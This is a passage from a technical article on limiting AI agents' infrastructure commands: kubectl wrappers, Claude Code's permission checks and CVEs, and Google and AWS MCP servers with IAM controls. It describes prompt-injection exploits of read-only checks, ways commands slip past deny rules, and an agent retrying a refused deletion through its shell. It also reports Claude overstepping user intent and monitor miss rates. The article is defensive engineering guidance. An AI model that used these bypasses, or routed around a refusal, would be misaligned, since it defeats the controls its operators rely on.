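The wrapper should pin the kubeconfig, context and namespace, and should also pin the kuberc file that contains the credential-program policy. The kubeconfig should hold credentials for a service account made for the agent. If it contains that account's token, `kubectl` doesn't need a credential program and the policy can be `DenyAll`. In pseudocode:

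```
FIXED = {--kubeconfig: agent's own file,
         --kuberc:     agent's own file,
         --context:    staging,
         --namespace:  payments}

run(subcommand, resource, name, flags):
    if subcommand is not in READS:            refuse
    if any flag is not in FLAGS[subcommand]:  refuse
    start kubectl with FIXED, the subcommand,
        the resource, the name and the flags
```

`FLAGS` is an allowlist of the few options the model may set for each subcommand, such as a label filter. It excludes the pinned flags, so the model can't supply a second `--context` and the wrapper doesn't depend on which of two values `kubectl` would use. It also excludes `--as`, `--token`, `--server`, `--raw` and `--all-namespaces`. Maintaining this list is practical for a tool with three or four subcommands. The wrapper must also check that the values supplied for the resource and name aren't themselves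 flags.

Defaults in kuberc can't replace pinning, because an explicit flag on the command line overrides them. The Kubernetes example uses kuberc to make `kubectl delete` require confirmation by default, but an agent can turn that off with a flag. Someone who edits the kuberc file can also add options that a command check won't see, because they never appear on the command line. This is another reason to pin the file and keep it where the agent can't write.

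Pinning works only if the agent has no other route to `kubectl`. An agent that also has an unrestricted shell can run `kubectl` directly with its own flags. The wrapper should also set the environment variables itself, since some of them select configuration files. Even then, the service account should have access only to the pinned namespace, so that the API server refuses any request for another namespace that the wrapper lets through.

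A single fixed namespace can be too narrow for faults that cross teams, such as a checkout failure caused by a database that another team runs. The wrapper can instead let the model choose from a short list of named targets, each with its own kubeconfig, context, namespace and service account. The model can then select "payments" or "databases" but cannot combine one target's credentials with another's address.

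## Claude Code's read-only check and the limits of blocking arguments

A wrapper for a few `kubectl` subcommands can list every flag it permits. That is much harder for an agent with a general shell, which can run any program on the machine. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, has such a shell, so it can run `kubectl` or `terraform` if they are installed.

Claude Code runs commands without asking the user if it classes them as read-only, because approving every directory listing would be tedious. This is safe only if the check also catches arguments that make such a command do more than read. Two security advisories in 2025 described commands that could run without a prompt and do damage.

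### Two flaws with the same precondition

The first flaw, CVE-2025-55284, became public in August 2025. *CVE-2025-55284 Detail*, its entry in the US government's National Vulnerability Database, attributes the flaw to an overly broad allowlist of safe commands, which let Claude Code read a file and send its contents over the network without the user's confirmation. Anthropic fixed this in version 1.0.4 and later forced everyone on versions before 1.0.24 to update.

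The second flaw, CVE-2025-66032, followed in December 2025 and concerned how the check parsed shell commands. GitLab's *CVE-2025-66032* (2025) traces the errors to short flags (one-letter options such as `-n` for `--namespace`) and to a shell variable that determines where the shell splits text into words. A command could pass the read-only check and then run arbitrary code. Version 1.0.93 fixed the flaw, which affected all earlier versions, including those with the fix for the first flaw.

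To exploit either flaw reliably, an attacker must get untrusted text into the agent's context. An instruction injected into a file or web page could make the model propose the attacker's command, which the check would wrongly class as safe. The shell would then run the command with the user's privileges, without a prompt asking the user to approve it.

On version 4.0 of the CVSS severity scale, which runs from 0 to 10, the first flaw scores 7.1 and the second 8.7. The first only exposes confidential data, while the second lets an attacker run arbitrary code, which can also alter data and disrupt systems. On the older version of the scale, GitLab lists 8.8 for the second flaw, while INCIBE's *CVE-2025-66032* (2025), from Spain's national cybersecurity institute, lists 9.8. GitLab's score assumes that the attack needs some action by the user. Removing only that assumption raises the score to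 9.8, which probably explains the difference.

### Four ways to get past an argument rule

Users can add their own rules to Claude Code. `Bash(kubectl get *)` in the allow list lets the agent run `kubectl get` followed by any text, including all the flags that change identity or target. Claude Code applies deny rules first, then rules that require a prompt, then allow rules. A narrow allow rule can't make an exception to a broad deny rule, so denying `Bash(aws *)` blocks even a harmless listing of storage buckets.

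In its current documentation, Anthropic calls patterns that try to constrain a command's arguments "fragile". Its example is a rule meant to limit `curl`, a program that fetches web addresses, to GitHub. The pattern matches only when GitHub's address comes directly after the program's name, so it misses requests that put an option first, use HTTPS or keep the address in a variable. A missed request causes an unnecessary prompt for the user under an allow rule, but gets past a deny rule.

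Such misses can occur because the check and the shell interpret the text differently. Before it starts a program, a shell replaces variables with their values, expands wildcards into file names and splits the line into words. A check that compares the original text with a pattern may therefore check a different command from the one that runs. Claude Code now asks before a command changes certain special shell variables, including the one involved in CVE-2025-66032. NVD's *CVE-2026-63108 Detail* describes a similar mismatch in Roo Code, a coding agent for text editors, whose check could miss a command nested inside another expression. The entry lists the product as unsupported, so a fix is unlikely.

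Even when the shell doesn't alter a command, a text pattern can miss an option that has several spellings. `kubectl` treats `-n payments` and `--namespace=payments` alike, but a pattern written for one won't match the other. An option's position can also prevent a match. Anthropic warns that a rule denying `git push` doesn't match when an option comes between the two words.

Even a check that reads every option correctly can be wrong about what a program does. `find` searches for files, but it has options that delete the files it finds or run another program on them. Claude Code prompts the user for approval before these actions, even if a rule allows `find`. It also does so when a read-only `docker` command selects a different Docker server, which is the same problem as `--context` in `kubectl`. CVE-2025-55284 is probably another example, since commands listed as safe could send data elsewhere.

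Some commands can be dangerous even without options. Roo Code's default list of approved commands once included `npm install`, which installs a project's JavaScript packages. That command also runs scripts that the project supplies, so opening a malicious project with automatic approval enabled could run the attacker's code, according to NVD's *CVE-2025-58374 Detail*. The Roo Code developers fixed this in version 3.26.0. Claude Code guards against a similar risk by asking before it runs a command that changes to another directory and runs `git` there, because the repository in that directory may contain programs that `git` starts automatically.

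Finally, a different program may have the same effect as a blocked one. In Claude Code, a rule that denies reading a file covers the built-in file tools and commands Claude Code recognises, such as `cat`, but not a Python script that opens the file. Chen and Lin (2026), in *One Goal, Many Commands*, tested 1,709 published agent blocklists on seven local file operations, but not on network or cloud commands. Depending on the operation, 69.0% to 98.6% of the lists that targeted it did not fully block it.

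Anthropic says that a deny rule covers the form of a command that Claude usually produces and "isn't a security boundary around the program". Such a rule can still stop many mistakes. For restrictions that must hold however the command is written, Anthropic recommends a *sandbox*, in which the operating system limits the files and network addresses that a process can reach. A sandbox protects the cluster itself less well. If it lets `kubectl` reach the API server, it can't distinguish a read from a deletion inside the encrypted connection, so the cluster's roles must control which operations are allowed.

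### What better checks repair

Several designs improve on matching patterns against the whole line. Each deals with some of the causes above.

| Repair | Check and shell differ | Several spellings | Powerful option | Another program |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parse a syntax tree | Reduces the differences | No effect | No effect | Finds programs later in the line |
| Permit only listed flags | No effect | Refuses unlisted spellings | Refuses unlisted options | Refuses unlisted programs |
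| Start the program without a shell | Removes the shell | No effect | No effect | Allows one program per call |
| Block known attack patterns | No effect | Blocks listed spellings | Blocks listed options | Blocks listed programs |

A *syntax tree* records the separate commands in a line, along with their arguments and any files they write to. For example, `kubectl get pods | grep checkout` searches the list of pods for one name. A check that splits the line at spaces and compares the second word with an allowlist finds `get` and ignores `grep`. A syntax tree contains both commands, so a check that uses the tree can require permission for each.

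When a line combines several commands, Claude Code runs it without a prompt only if every part is permitted. A deny rule applies if any part matches it, even inside a loop. Claude Code ignores certain prefixes, such as `timeout 30`, when it compares a command with its rules. It checks output files separately, so in `kubectl get deployment checkout -o yaml > checkout.yaml`, permission for `kubectl get` doesn't cover writing `checkout.yaml`.

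A syntax tree built before the shell runs contains variables whose values the parser may not know. According to Cornelißen's *Coding-Agenten* (2026), advisories published in October 2026 reported mismatches between the check and the shell in Roo Code and Mistral Vibe, even though Mistral Vibe uses a syntax-tree parser. When the parser can't resolve part of a command, the safest response is to refuse the command or ask the user. Claude Code asks when it can't fully parse a command, and always asks about commands longer than 10,000 characters. This causes extra prompts for legitimate commands with unusual syntax.

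Parsing a command also doesn't reveal what its options mean. The parse tree will show that `--force` belongs to `kubectl delete`, but somebody still has to write the rule that forbids it.

A flag allowlist for each subcommand, like `FLAGS` in the `kubectl` wrapper, handles options better because an alternative spelling that isn't on the list can't get past the check. If the list has `--namespace` but not `-n`, the check rejects the short form and the agent has to write the long one.

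Somebody has to judge every listed flag, though, and a wrong judgement recreates CVE-2025-55284 on a smaller scale. A list of flag names also doesn't restrict values such as `--replicas=0`, which need rules over structured arguments. It doesn't restrict behaviour set by a file either, such as running the credential program named in a kubeconfig. Some text-processing programs accept a short script as an ordinary argument, which no list of flags restricts, so it is better to leave them off the list of allowed programs.

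Another option is to start programs without a shell. The application gives the operating system a program and a list of separate arguments:

```
["kubectl", "get", "pods", "--namespace=payments"]
```

`kubectl` receives exactly the words that the check examined. No shell runs that could substitute a variable or start a second command, so the check and a shell can't interpret the command differently. But `kubectl` still interprets its own options and can start a credential program.

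Without a shell, the agent loses pipes, which pass one program's output to another. This matters little for `kubectl`, because `get` can filter by label and the wrapper can shorten the output. A coding agent that constantly searches, sorts and counts text would need pipes more. Claude Code keeps the shell and offers *hooks*, which are user-supplied programs that inspect each proposed command before it runs. A team could put a flag allowlist for `kubectl` in a hook and keep the shell available for the agent's other work. Since the shell will still interpret the line after the hook checks it, the hook should refuse any line that involves `kubectl` and contains variables or combined commands.

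### The case for keeping a blocklist

Blocklists still have some value. *A Deterministic Control Plane for LLM Coding Agents* (Madatha, 2026) proposes one whose entries come from documented attacks. One entry blocks downloading a script and running it immediately, which Madatha links to the 2021 attack on Codecov, a code-testing service. Others block changes to system-wide `git` settings and writes to places from which programs start automatically. The blocklist applies to every agent, including coordinating agents whose tools are otherwise unrestricted.

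Madatha uses the blocklist alongside an allowlist. Each agent belongs to a tier with a fixed set of tools, and the read-only tier has no shell. For agents that do need a shell, the blocklist removes some commands that nobody should have to approve. It takes little compute, and a reviewer can ask which incident justifies each entry. A second scan checks the lines a coding agent has added to the project's files and can catch a forbidden command the agent wrote into a script.

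The evidence for the design is limited. Madatha tested whether each mechanism detects deliberately introduced violations, and left its effect on developers' work to later research. Such tests show that the patterns match what they should, but don't measure how many real attacks the list would stop or how easily an attacker could write the same command differently. The published patterns cover package installation, `git` and persistence on the local machine, so a team running infrastructure agents would need to add entries for `kubectl` and the cloud tools based on its own incidents.

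Madatha insists on ordinary code for all these controls, arguing that one non-deterministic component can't be a trustworthy control for another. Determinism makes a rule easy to test, since the same command always gets the same answer, but it doesn't make the list complete. An attacker who finds a form of a command that the patterns miss can use it every time.

### When the check asks a person

In Claude Code's manual mode, a command that no rule settles goes to the user, who can run it once, refuse it or, in many cases, approve similar commands for the future. This fallback depends on people paying attention to the prompts. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports the widely repeated figure that users accept 93% of them, but gives no sample size or period. Anthropic connects this rate with "approval fatigue", in which people stop paying close attention to what they approve.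 Auto mode launched in March 2026, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* (2026). By August, Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) put the acceptance rate at 97%.

A high acceptance rate doesn't prove that people are careless, because a careful reviewer will accept 97 of 100 proposed commands if 97 are harmless. Anthropic concedes that most prompts probably concern routine commands. An experiment in the August article is better evidence. Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor for a coding study, without telling them which behaviour it was measuring. Once per session, the prompt displayed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more earlier prompts.

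The testers worked in an artificial environment and had nothing of their own to lose. An engineer who sees a production cluster's name in a prompt may well be more careful, but the experiment can't show how much more. Even so, most testers missed the command early on, so fatigue explains only part of the result.

Anthropic ran the experiment to compare people with *auto mode*, in which a second language model, the classifier, approves or blocks commands. The classifier blocked 937 of the same 1,053 commands, or 89%. People blocked only six of the commands it allowed, so requiring approval from both would have stopped 943. These results call for some caution because Anthropic sells auto mode and the experiment tested only one kind of planted command. An earlier version of the classifier missed 17% of 52 real cases in which Claude had gone beyond what its user wanted. It usually detected the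 danger but wrongly classified the action as one the user had consented to.

Anthropic describes two such cases in infrastructure work. In one, Claude tried to kill processes across roughly two thousand pods and queued deletions that would have destroyed running training jobs. In the other, an employee asked for read-only access to billing, and Claude chose a cloud role with full administrative control. The classifier stopped both. To catch the second, a reviewer has to know what the role permits, because the command does grant the requested access, along with much more.

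People also see fewer permission prompts when they turn their answers into rules. Claude Code offers to stop asking about a kind of command, and for shell commands it saves that choice for later sessions in the same repository. By June 2026, 49.5% of active command-line users had written an allow rule for the shell by hand. Many of these rules cover an entire interpreter such as Python, which can run nearly anything. A quarter of interactive sessions started with permission prompts turned off. Auto mode sets aside the broadest allow rules so that the classifier checks the commands they cover, although Anthropic says its list of rules to set aside "will inevitably be incomplete".

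Anthropic still recommends that people personally review high-stakes changes to production infrastructure. That advice is hard to reconcile with a 13.6% detection rate if the review consists of the same prompts people approve all day. It makes more sense if engineers review a small number of changes, each as a whole. Claude Code users reject 39% of the plans Claude presents for approval, against 3% of individual permission requests. They may reject plans for reasons unrelated to safety, but they evidently read them. An infrastructure agent could present one plan that names the cluster, the objects and the intended changes, and run its routine reads without asking. The permissions in the agent's role should still limit the damage a hasty approval can do.

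## Google's and Amazon's command servers for agents

Google and Amazon both publish tool servers that run cloud commands for agents. A *tool server* is a program that provides tools an agent can call, usually over the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard format for such calls. The agent doesn't need a shell, because it sends a single `gcloud` or `aws` command to the server, which can reject the command before running it. This should avoid much of the trouble that shell syntax causes for Claude Code's check, but the server still has to check whether each command is acceptable.

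Google's servers decide whether to allow a command based on its name. Amazon's server looks up the API action that the command would trigger. Each cloud's permission system, called *identity and access management* (IAM), then checks whether the caller's identity is allowed to make the resulting request.

### Google's local server and its lists of names

Google Cloud's *gcloud MCP Server* describes a program that runs on the user's machine and has one tool, `run_gcloud_command`. The user can give it an allowlist or a denylist (Google's word for a blocklist) of commands.

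`gcloud` arranges its commands as a tree. In `gcloud compute instances delete web-1`, the words `compute` and `instances` are groups and `delete` is the command, so a list entry can name a whole group or just one command. Google also releases early versions of many commands, which users select by putting `alpha` or `beta` in front of the group. `gcloud beta compute instances delete web-1` deletes the same virtual machine, but a check that compares words from the left won't match it to an entry that starts with `compute`, because `beta` comes first.

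A safe check handles the early versions differently in the two lists:

```
check(command):
    full = group and command words after "gcloud"
    base = full without a leading "alpha" or "beta"
    if base begins with an entry in DENY:    refuse
    if there is no ALLOW list:               run
    if full begins with an entry in ALLOW:   run
    otherwise:                               refuse
```

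On Google's server, denying `compute instances delete` also denies its alpha and beta versions, while allowing `compute instances list` permits only the stable version. An alpha or beta version may have flags that nobody reviewed when they approved the stable one. The server has to match whole words, or an entry for one group could match another group whose name starts with the same letters. It checks the denylist first so that an administrator can allow a group and still exclude one command in it.

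Google Cloud says the server is a preview, isn't officially supported, and may change in backward-incompatible ways. Anyone relying on the lists should therefore test them after each upgrade with a denied command, its beta version, and a command that matches both lists.

By default, Google's server refuses commands that can run arbitrary input or open an interactive session. An agent logged in to a virtual machine, for instance, can run commands there that no list of `gcloud` commands covers. The default refusals aren't meant to protect cloud resources from deletion. For that, Google Cloud refers users to the permissions of the account that `gcloud` is using, because the agent has exactly the same permissions. To restrict them, the user can make `gcloud` impersonate a service account with a limited role.

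### The hosted server can still delete things

Google also runs a server of this kind on its own infrastructure, in a remote sandbox. It accepts commands for `gcloud` and for `bq`, the command-line tool of the BigQuery data warehouse. According to Google Cloud's *Use the Cloud CLI remote MCP server*, it doesn't support `gcloud auth`, `gcloud config` or `gcloud iam service-accounts`, among others. The first two change the identity and settings that later commands use, much like `kubectl config use-context`. The third manages service accounts and can create keys for them, which an agent could keep using after its session ends.

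The server can still do great damage with commands outside those groups. The guide's own examples include creating a network, opening a firewall port, canceling a running query and changing who has access to a dataset. As the last example shows, blocking one identity-related group doesn't stop an agent from changing permissions, because many cloud services have their own commands for that.

The name of a `bq` command is a poor guide to what it will do. The server refuses `bq init`, `bq shell` and `bq pyshell`, but it must accept `bq query` for agents to run any queries. A query can read or change data, depending on its SQL. Flags can also make a query change data. In one of Google Cloud's examples, they schedule an ordinary `SELECT` to run every day and store the result in a sales table, so a check that classed the command as a read because of its name or the word `SELECT` would be wrong.

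### Refusals in code and requests to the model

A tool server sends the model a description of each tool, which the model uses to decide what to call. In the description of `run_gcloud_command`, reproduced in Google Cloud's *MCP Reference*, Google warns that the tool can create, update or delete resources and says that an agent "MUST NOT" run twelve listed commands. This list differs from the one in the user guide.

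| Command or group | Unsupported, according to the user guide | Forbidden in the tool description |
|---|---|---|
| `auth`, `config`, `init`, `survey` | Yes | Yes |
| `iam service-accounts` | Yes | Not listed |
| `app deploy`, `app instances ssh`, `billing`, `components`, `docker`, `feedback`, `info`, `meta` | Not listed | Yes |
| `compute instances delete` | Not listed | No, it is the example of a destructive command |

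A check in the server's code blocks a command regardless of what the model has read. A prohibition in the description is only text in the model's context, alongside the user's request and any log lines the agent has fetched, so the model can overlook it or follow an injected instruction instead.

The code may also refuse the eight commands in the third row, because Google Cloud says the guide's list gives only examples and can change without notice. A team that depends on one of these refusals can check by sending the command directly to the server, without a model, in a test project. If the server runs the command, the only protection was the model following its instructions.

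`iam service-accounts` has the opposite mismatch. The server refuses this command group, but the description doesn't warn the model, so an agent is likely to try it and get an error. Google's description also tells the model to correct the syntax or flags and try again after an error. That is useful after a typing mistake, but after a deliberate refusal it encourages the agent to look for a variant that works.

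Some of the other instructions would make commands easier to check if the server enforced them. Google asks the model to join each long flag to its value with an equals sign, as in `--zone=us-central1-a`, so a parser can tell a value from a command name without knowing every flag. The tool also takes the contents of input files as part of the call, so a check on the call could inspect a build configuration before `gcloud` uses it.

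Google Cloud also offers Model Armor, an optional service that screens prompts and responses for malicious content. It could catch some injected instructions, but it doesn't limit what a command may do. If logging is enabled, it records the whole payload, so sensitive command output may end up in another log.

### Two settings called "project"

A *project* in Google Cloud is a container for resources, with its own permissions and billing. Each call to the hosted server requires a parameter named `project`, and most `gcloud` commands also take a `--project` flag. They don't have to match:

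```
project: projects/agent-tools
command: gcloud compute instances delete web-1
         --zone=us-central1-a --project=prod-payments
```

This call deletes a virtual machine in `prod-payments`. The parameter only identifies the project through which the agent uses the command server. Google checks that the server's API is enabled in that project and uses the project for billing and quotas.

According to Google Cloud, `gcloud` uses the project in `--billing-project` if the command has no `--project` flag. The description requires at least one of the two flags. One of the log-reading examples in Google Cloud's user guide has neither flag and puts the project only in the parameter. A developer who copies that example could easily conclude that the parameter selects the target.

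An approval prompt that shows "project: agent-tools" above a long command is therefore misleading, and so is a check that compares only the parameter with a list of permitted projects. The check also needs to read the flags inside the command. IAM is a more reliable limit because Google Cloud enforces it against the resources the command acts on. If the agent's identity has no role in `prod-payments`, it can't delete the machine, whatever the parameter contains. Google Cloud recommends a separate identity for agents, which also separates their actions from an engineer's in the audit log.

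### Classifying by API action

Users install and run the AWS API server themselves. The agent can send it any valid `aws` command, and by default the server runs whatever the user's credentials permit. Setting `READ_OPERATIONS_ONLY` to true makes the server check what kind of API action the command would perform.

The classification comes from Amazon's Service Authorization Reference, which lists the actions of each AWS service and gives every action an access level: List, Read, Write, Tagging or Permissions management. Here is the lookup for a command that fetches a file from S3, Amazon's storage service:

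1. The agent proposes `aws s3api get-object --bucket reports --key march.csv march.csv`.
2. The server confirms that this is a valid `aws` command and identifies the service as S3 and the operation as `GetObject`.
3. In the reference, the access level of `s3:GetObject` is Read, so the server runs the command with the configured credentials.
4. S3 receives the request and checks whether IAM permits those credentials to read the object.

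For `aws s3api delete-object`, the same lookup leads to `s3:DeleteObject`, whose level is Write. The server refuses, and no request reaches S3.

Amazon does most of the classifying in this design. AWS's newer hosted server can reach more than 15,000 APIs, according to AWS, far more than a customer could review and classify by hand. An action's class also stays the same regardless of how the model orders the flags or formats the output. But the class doesn't depend on which object the command reads. Fetching a public price list and fetching the payroll are both `GetObject`, and only an IAM policy that names the permitted buckets can allow one and refuse the other.

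The lookup is also less direct than the example suggests, because one action can control several operations and one operation can need several actions, as AWS's *Actions, resources, and condition keys for Amazon ECS MCP Service* explains. For example, the operation `ListObjectsV2` requires the permission `s3:ListBucket`. A server that searched the reference for an action named `ListObjectsV2` would find none, and would have to refuse a harmless listing or handle it as a special case.

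### Tags and permissions

The server's documentation is ambiguous about whether read-only mode allows tagging and permission changes. In its table of settings, AWS says that the mode allows operations whose access level "is not Write", which, taken literally, includes the Tagging and Permissions management levels. Further down, it says that the server compares each command with a list of known read-only actions and runs only those on the list. Most readers would expect that list to exclude tagging and permission changes.

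| Command after `aws s3api` | Access level | Rule "anything but Write" | Rule "List and Read only" |
|---|---|---|---|
| `get-object` | Read | Run | Run |
| `delete-object` | Write | Refuse | Refuse |
| `put-object-tagging` | Tagging | Run | Refuse |
| `put-bucket-policy` | Permissions management | Run | Refuse |

The last row matters most. A bucket policy controls who can use the bucket, so an agent that can replace the policy could expose every file in the bucket to outsiders. Adding a tag can also open a resource to more people if the company's IAM policies grant access according to tags, as some do.

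The two descriptions may both be accurate. If the server builds its list of "read-only" actions from every action not classed as Write, it does check an allowlist, but the list includes actions that change tags and permissions. AWS's *service reference* warns that the metadata in Amazon's machine-readable edition can differ from the reference's tables, so a server that loads that edition might class an action differently from an administrator who looks it up in the table.

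An operator can check an installed version in a few minutes by turning on read-only mode and trying to tag an object and change a bucket policy in a disposable account. In production, it is better to use credentials that don't allow either change. AWS suggests a role with its `ReadOnlyAccess` policy for agents that only inspect resources. With that role, an agent can't change a tag or a permission even if the server's list has a mistake.

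### What the AWS API server does on the local machine

The `REQUIRE_MUTATION_CONSENT` setting, off by default like read-only mode, makes the server ask the user before any operation that isn't read-only. It works only in applications that support *elicitation*, an MCP feature that lets a server request an answer from the user through the agent's application. If the server uses the same classification here, any write it misclassifies as a read would also run without a prompt. Users are also likely to show the inattention that Anthropic measured in its testers, particularly if an agent makes many small changes.

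The server always refuses a few commands that start other programs on the user's machine. AWS lists two for installing and uninstalling a deployment agent, and four for connecting to machines in a data-processing cluster or copying files to and from them. AWS's older documentation also listed one from the OpsWorks service. As with Google's default refusals, the concern is where the command runs, because IAM can limit the requests such a program sends to Amazon but not what it does to local files.

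Ordinary reads can also affect local files. The `get-object` command in the example saves the object as `march.csv` and may overwrite an existing file of that name. AWS states that "read-only" describes the API call, not the file system. It warns that copying files from S3 can overwrite local ones without confirmation, and that some read-only operations return credentials.

A third setting controls which local files a command may use:

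- `workdir`, the default, confines file arguments to a working directory.
- `unrestricted` permits any file that the user can access.
- `no-access` refuses commands with local file arguments, though S3 addresses and printing to the terminal still work.

The default restriction covers only files that the command names directly. A template in the working directory can refer to files elsewhere on the disk, and AWS says the `aws` program follows those references without applying the restriction. To catch them, a check on file arguments would have to parse every file format that `aws` reads. Setting `no-access` should prevent this because the agent can't pass in the template, but it also blocks every other command that needs a file as input.

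The same documentation still contains older statements that the server can read and write anywhere the user can. These statements conflict with the new default, but it is safer to assume that they are right. AWS provides a container image for the server. In a container, the operating system limits the server to the directories that the user shares with it. This limit also applies to files that other files refer to.

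AWS also recommends against connecting the server to untrusted data, such as logs in CloudWatch (Amazon's log service) that contain raw text from users. A troubleshooting agent can hardly follow this advice, because its job is to read such logs. It can still follow AWS's other recommendation, which is to use credentials with only the permissions the task needs. AWS calls IAM permissions "the primary and most reliable security control" and describes read-only mode as an extra layer.

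### Amazon's condition keys

AWS now tells users of the AWS API server to move to the AWS MCP Server, which Amazon hosts. AWS released it in preview in late 2025 with three other managed servers, for EKS, the container service ECS, and the machine-learning service SageMaker. These servers mainly add a way for IAM to recognise requests that come through them.

A managed server authenticates the agent's request and forwards it to the service that will carry it out, such as S3. It attaches two *condition keys*, which are facts about the request that an IAM policy can test. `aws:ViaAWSMCPService` is true for any request from a managed server, and `aws:CalledViaAWSMCP` contains that server's name. Amazon's infrastructure sets both keys, so the agent can't forge them. The service then allows or denies the request based on the caller's ordinary IAM policies.

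AWS gives a policy that lets an agent read from S3 but not delete. In shortened form:

```
ALLOW  s3:GetObject, s3:ListBucket
       on every resource

DENY   s3:DeleteObject, s3:DeleteBucket
       on every resource
       if aws:ViaAWSMCPService is true
```

IAM refuses any request that no policy allows, and a matching deny overrides every allow. The deny statement therefore matters when another policy lets the caller delete objects, as is often the case for an engineer's role. The engineer can still delete objects directly, but an agent using the same role through a managed server can't. Kubernetes roles can't distinguish the agent from the engineer when the agent uses the engineer's credentials.

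The distinction is lost if the agent can reach S3 another way. When a coding agent runs `aws` in its shell, or runs a Python script that contacts S3, the request never passes through a managed server. AWS acknowledges that the key isn't set in that case and the deny statement doesn't apply. Servers that customers run themselves, including the older AWS API server, don't set the key either. The table assumes that the policy above is in force and the AWS API server has its default settings.

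| Route to S3 | Read an object | Delete it, if the role permits deletion | Delete it, if the role doesn't |
|---|---|---|---|
| Engineer runs `aws` | Allowed | Allowed | Refused |
| Agent uses a managed server | Allowed | Refused | Refused |
| Agent runs `aws` in a shell | Allowed | Allowed | Refused |
| Agent uses the AWS API server | Allowed | Allowed | Refused |

Only a role without delete permission blocks the deletion on every route. The situation in the third row can arise even when nobody is attacking the agent. If an agent is told to delete old reports and the managed server returns "access denied", it may naturally try the same deletion in the shell, because it has learned to work around errors.

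AWS recommends removing general-purpose tools such as the shell from agents that need only the tool servers, and limiting the role itself for all others. A developer who writes the agent's code can narrow a role for each task by requesting temporary credentials with a *session policy*. The agent then has only the permissions found in both:

effective permissions = role's permissions ∩ session policy

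If the session policy is `ReadOnlyAccess`, even a broad role can only read. This protects against a shell only if the shell receives the temporary credentials and can't obtain the original role's credentials. Users of a ready-made agent can't add session policies to its calls, so they have to configure a narrow role before they start it. Their company can also set a *permission boundary*, which limits what a role can ever permit. However, a boundary on an engineer's own role restricts the engineer as much as the agent.

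### Writing the conditions correctly

The S3 policy is a blocklist, so it stops only the two actions it names. If the engineer's role also permits `s3:PutObject`, an agent using a managed server can't delete a report but can still overwrite it with an empty file. For a stricter rule, an IAM deny statement can use `NotAction`, which matches every action except those listed. Denying everything except `GetObject` and `ListBucket` when `aws:ViaAWSMCPService` is true makes the rule an allowlist for the managed servers without changing the engineer's direct access.

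Negative conditions can block more than intended. Another AWS example policy is meant to stop agents from managing EKS clusters through any server except the one made for EKS. It denies EKS actions if `aws:CalledViaAWSMCP` is not equal to the EKS server's name. But the key is absent when an engineer runs `aws` directly, and IAM treats a "not equal" test on an absent key as true, so the policy would also block engineers' direct EKS operations. The version in AWS's longer guide avoids this by denying the actions only if `aws:ViaAWSMCPService` is also true.

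An administrator can check the effect in CloudTrail, Amazon's record of API calls, which lists the managed server's name in entries for requests it forwarded. AWS notes that these entries are data events, which customers have to enable. Until they do, a search for the agent's calls returns nothing, and the administrator could wrongly conclude that the agent was idle.

### Deny policies that stopped working

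Before the condition keys, AWS used dedicated IAM actions to control access to the AWS MCP Server. A company could deny `aws-mcp:InvokeMcp` to keep people off the server, or deny `aws-mcp:CallReadWriteTool` to restrict them to its read-only tools. AWS now warns that policies using these actions "no longer have any effect".

The service behind the AWS MCP Server now makes the access decision. The server itself no longer checks with IAM whether the caller may invoke it, so the old deny statements have no request to match. They remain in the policy, look correct to a reviewer, and cause no error, but an agent they once blocked can now use the server for anything the caller's other permissions allow.

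The change may also affect companies that never wrote a deny statement. Users used to need the `InvokeMcp` permission to use the server, so it was closed by default. The server no longer requires its own permission, so unless a company blocks it, anyone with AWS credentials can use it within the limits of their existing roles.

AWS's replacement denies every action when `aws:ViaAWSMCPService` is true. Companies can apply such a rule to a whole organisation through a service control policy, which caps the permissions of every account in it. AWS says support for the new model varies by server, so customers should check the other managed servers separately. For some of them, Amazon's authorization reference has listed separate permissions for calling tools. *Actions, resources, and condition keys for Amazon EKS MCP Server*, for example, has listed one for "privileged tools".

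A test request would have revealed the change, but reading the policy would not have. An administrator who relies on a deny rule can schedule a harmless call that the rule should block and set an alert for when the call succeeds.

### Google's rule for whole tools

Google kept its permission for calling tools. Anyone who uses one of its hosted servers needs `mcp.tools.call`, in addition to the permissions for whatever the tool then does. Google Cloud's *Prevent read-write MCP tool use* gives a deny rule based on that permission:

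```
DENY  mcp.tools.call
      to everyone
      if tool.isReadOnly is false or missing
```

Providers label their tools to show whether they only read data. The rule treats an unlabeled tool as one that can write, so a new tool stays blocked until someone labels it read-only. This works well for servers with many narrow tools, because an agent can call a tool that lists resources while Google refuses its calls to one that deletes them.

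`run_gcloud_command` is a single tool for reading, creating and deleting resources. Google's description doesn't limit it to reads, so it shouldn't carry the read-only label. A rule that allows only tools with that label then blocks every call to it, whether the command lists instances (`gcloud compute instances list`) or deletes one, which effectively disables the server.

Google's attributes can't express Amazon's S3 policy either. Google Cloud checks them only for `mcp.tools.call` and doesn't allow policies to combine them with other permissions, so an administrator can't write "deny deletion of virtual machines if the request came through a tool server". The attributes also don't cover Google's tool server for Resource Manager, the service that organises projects and folders.

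The rule has the same gap as Amazon's keys when the agent has a shell. An agent that runs `gcloud` in the shell doesn't call a hosted tool, so Google has no reason to check `mcp.tools.call`. The local server, which starts `gcloud` on the user's machine, also avoids that check. A similar rule in Google Cloud's *Control MCP use with Identity and Access Management* admits only one approved application, identified by its OAuth client ID (the identifier an application uses when a user signs in through it). This rule can keep unapproved agents off the hosted servers, but it doesn't restrict the commands that the approved one sends.

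Google lets administrators attach a deny policy to a project, a folder or the whole organisation. An agent reaches the command server through the project named in the `project` parameter, which may differ from the project its command changes. A policy attached only to `prod-payments` therefore probably doesn't apply when the parameter names `agent-tools`, even if the command deletes something in `prod-payments`. Attaching the policy to a folder or organisation that contains both projects avoids the problem.

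An administrator who wants an agent to inspect virtual machines through the hosted server but not delete them has to leave `run_gcloud_command` available and give the agent its own identity with a read-only role in the target project. The deny rule can still block other tools that make changes if its condition exempts `run_gcloud_command` by name. If the agent then tries to delete a machine, Google will accept the call and start `gcloud`, but refuse the deletion when the request reaches the virtual-machine service.

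## Progent and the evidence on argument rules under injected instructions

Google's command server receives a whole `gcloud` command as one string, so a check has to parse the string before applying any rules. If a tool takes its inputs as separate, named arguments, a check can compare each argument with a rule directly. Progent, a research system from the University of California, Berkeley, and two other universities, does this for every tool call. Shi, He and colleagues (2025) also measured how often injected instructions succeed with and without Progent's rules.

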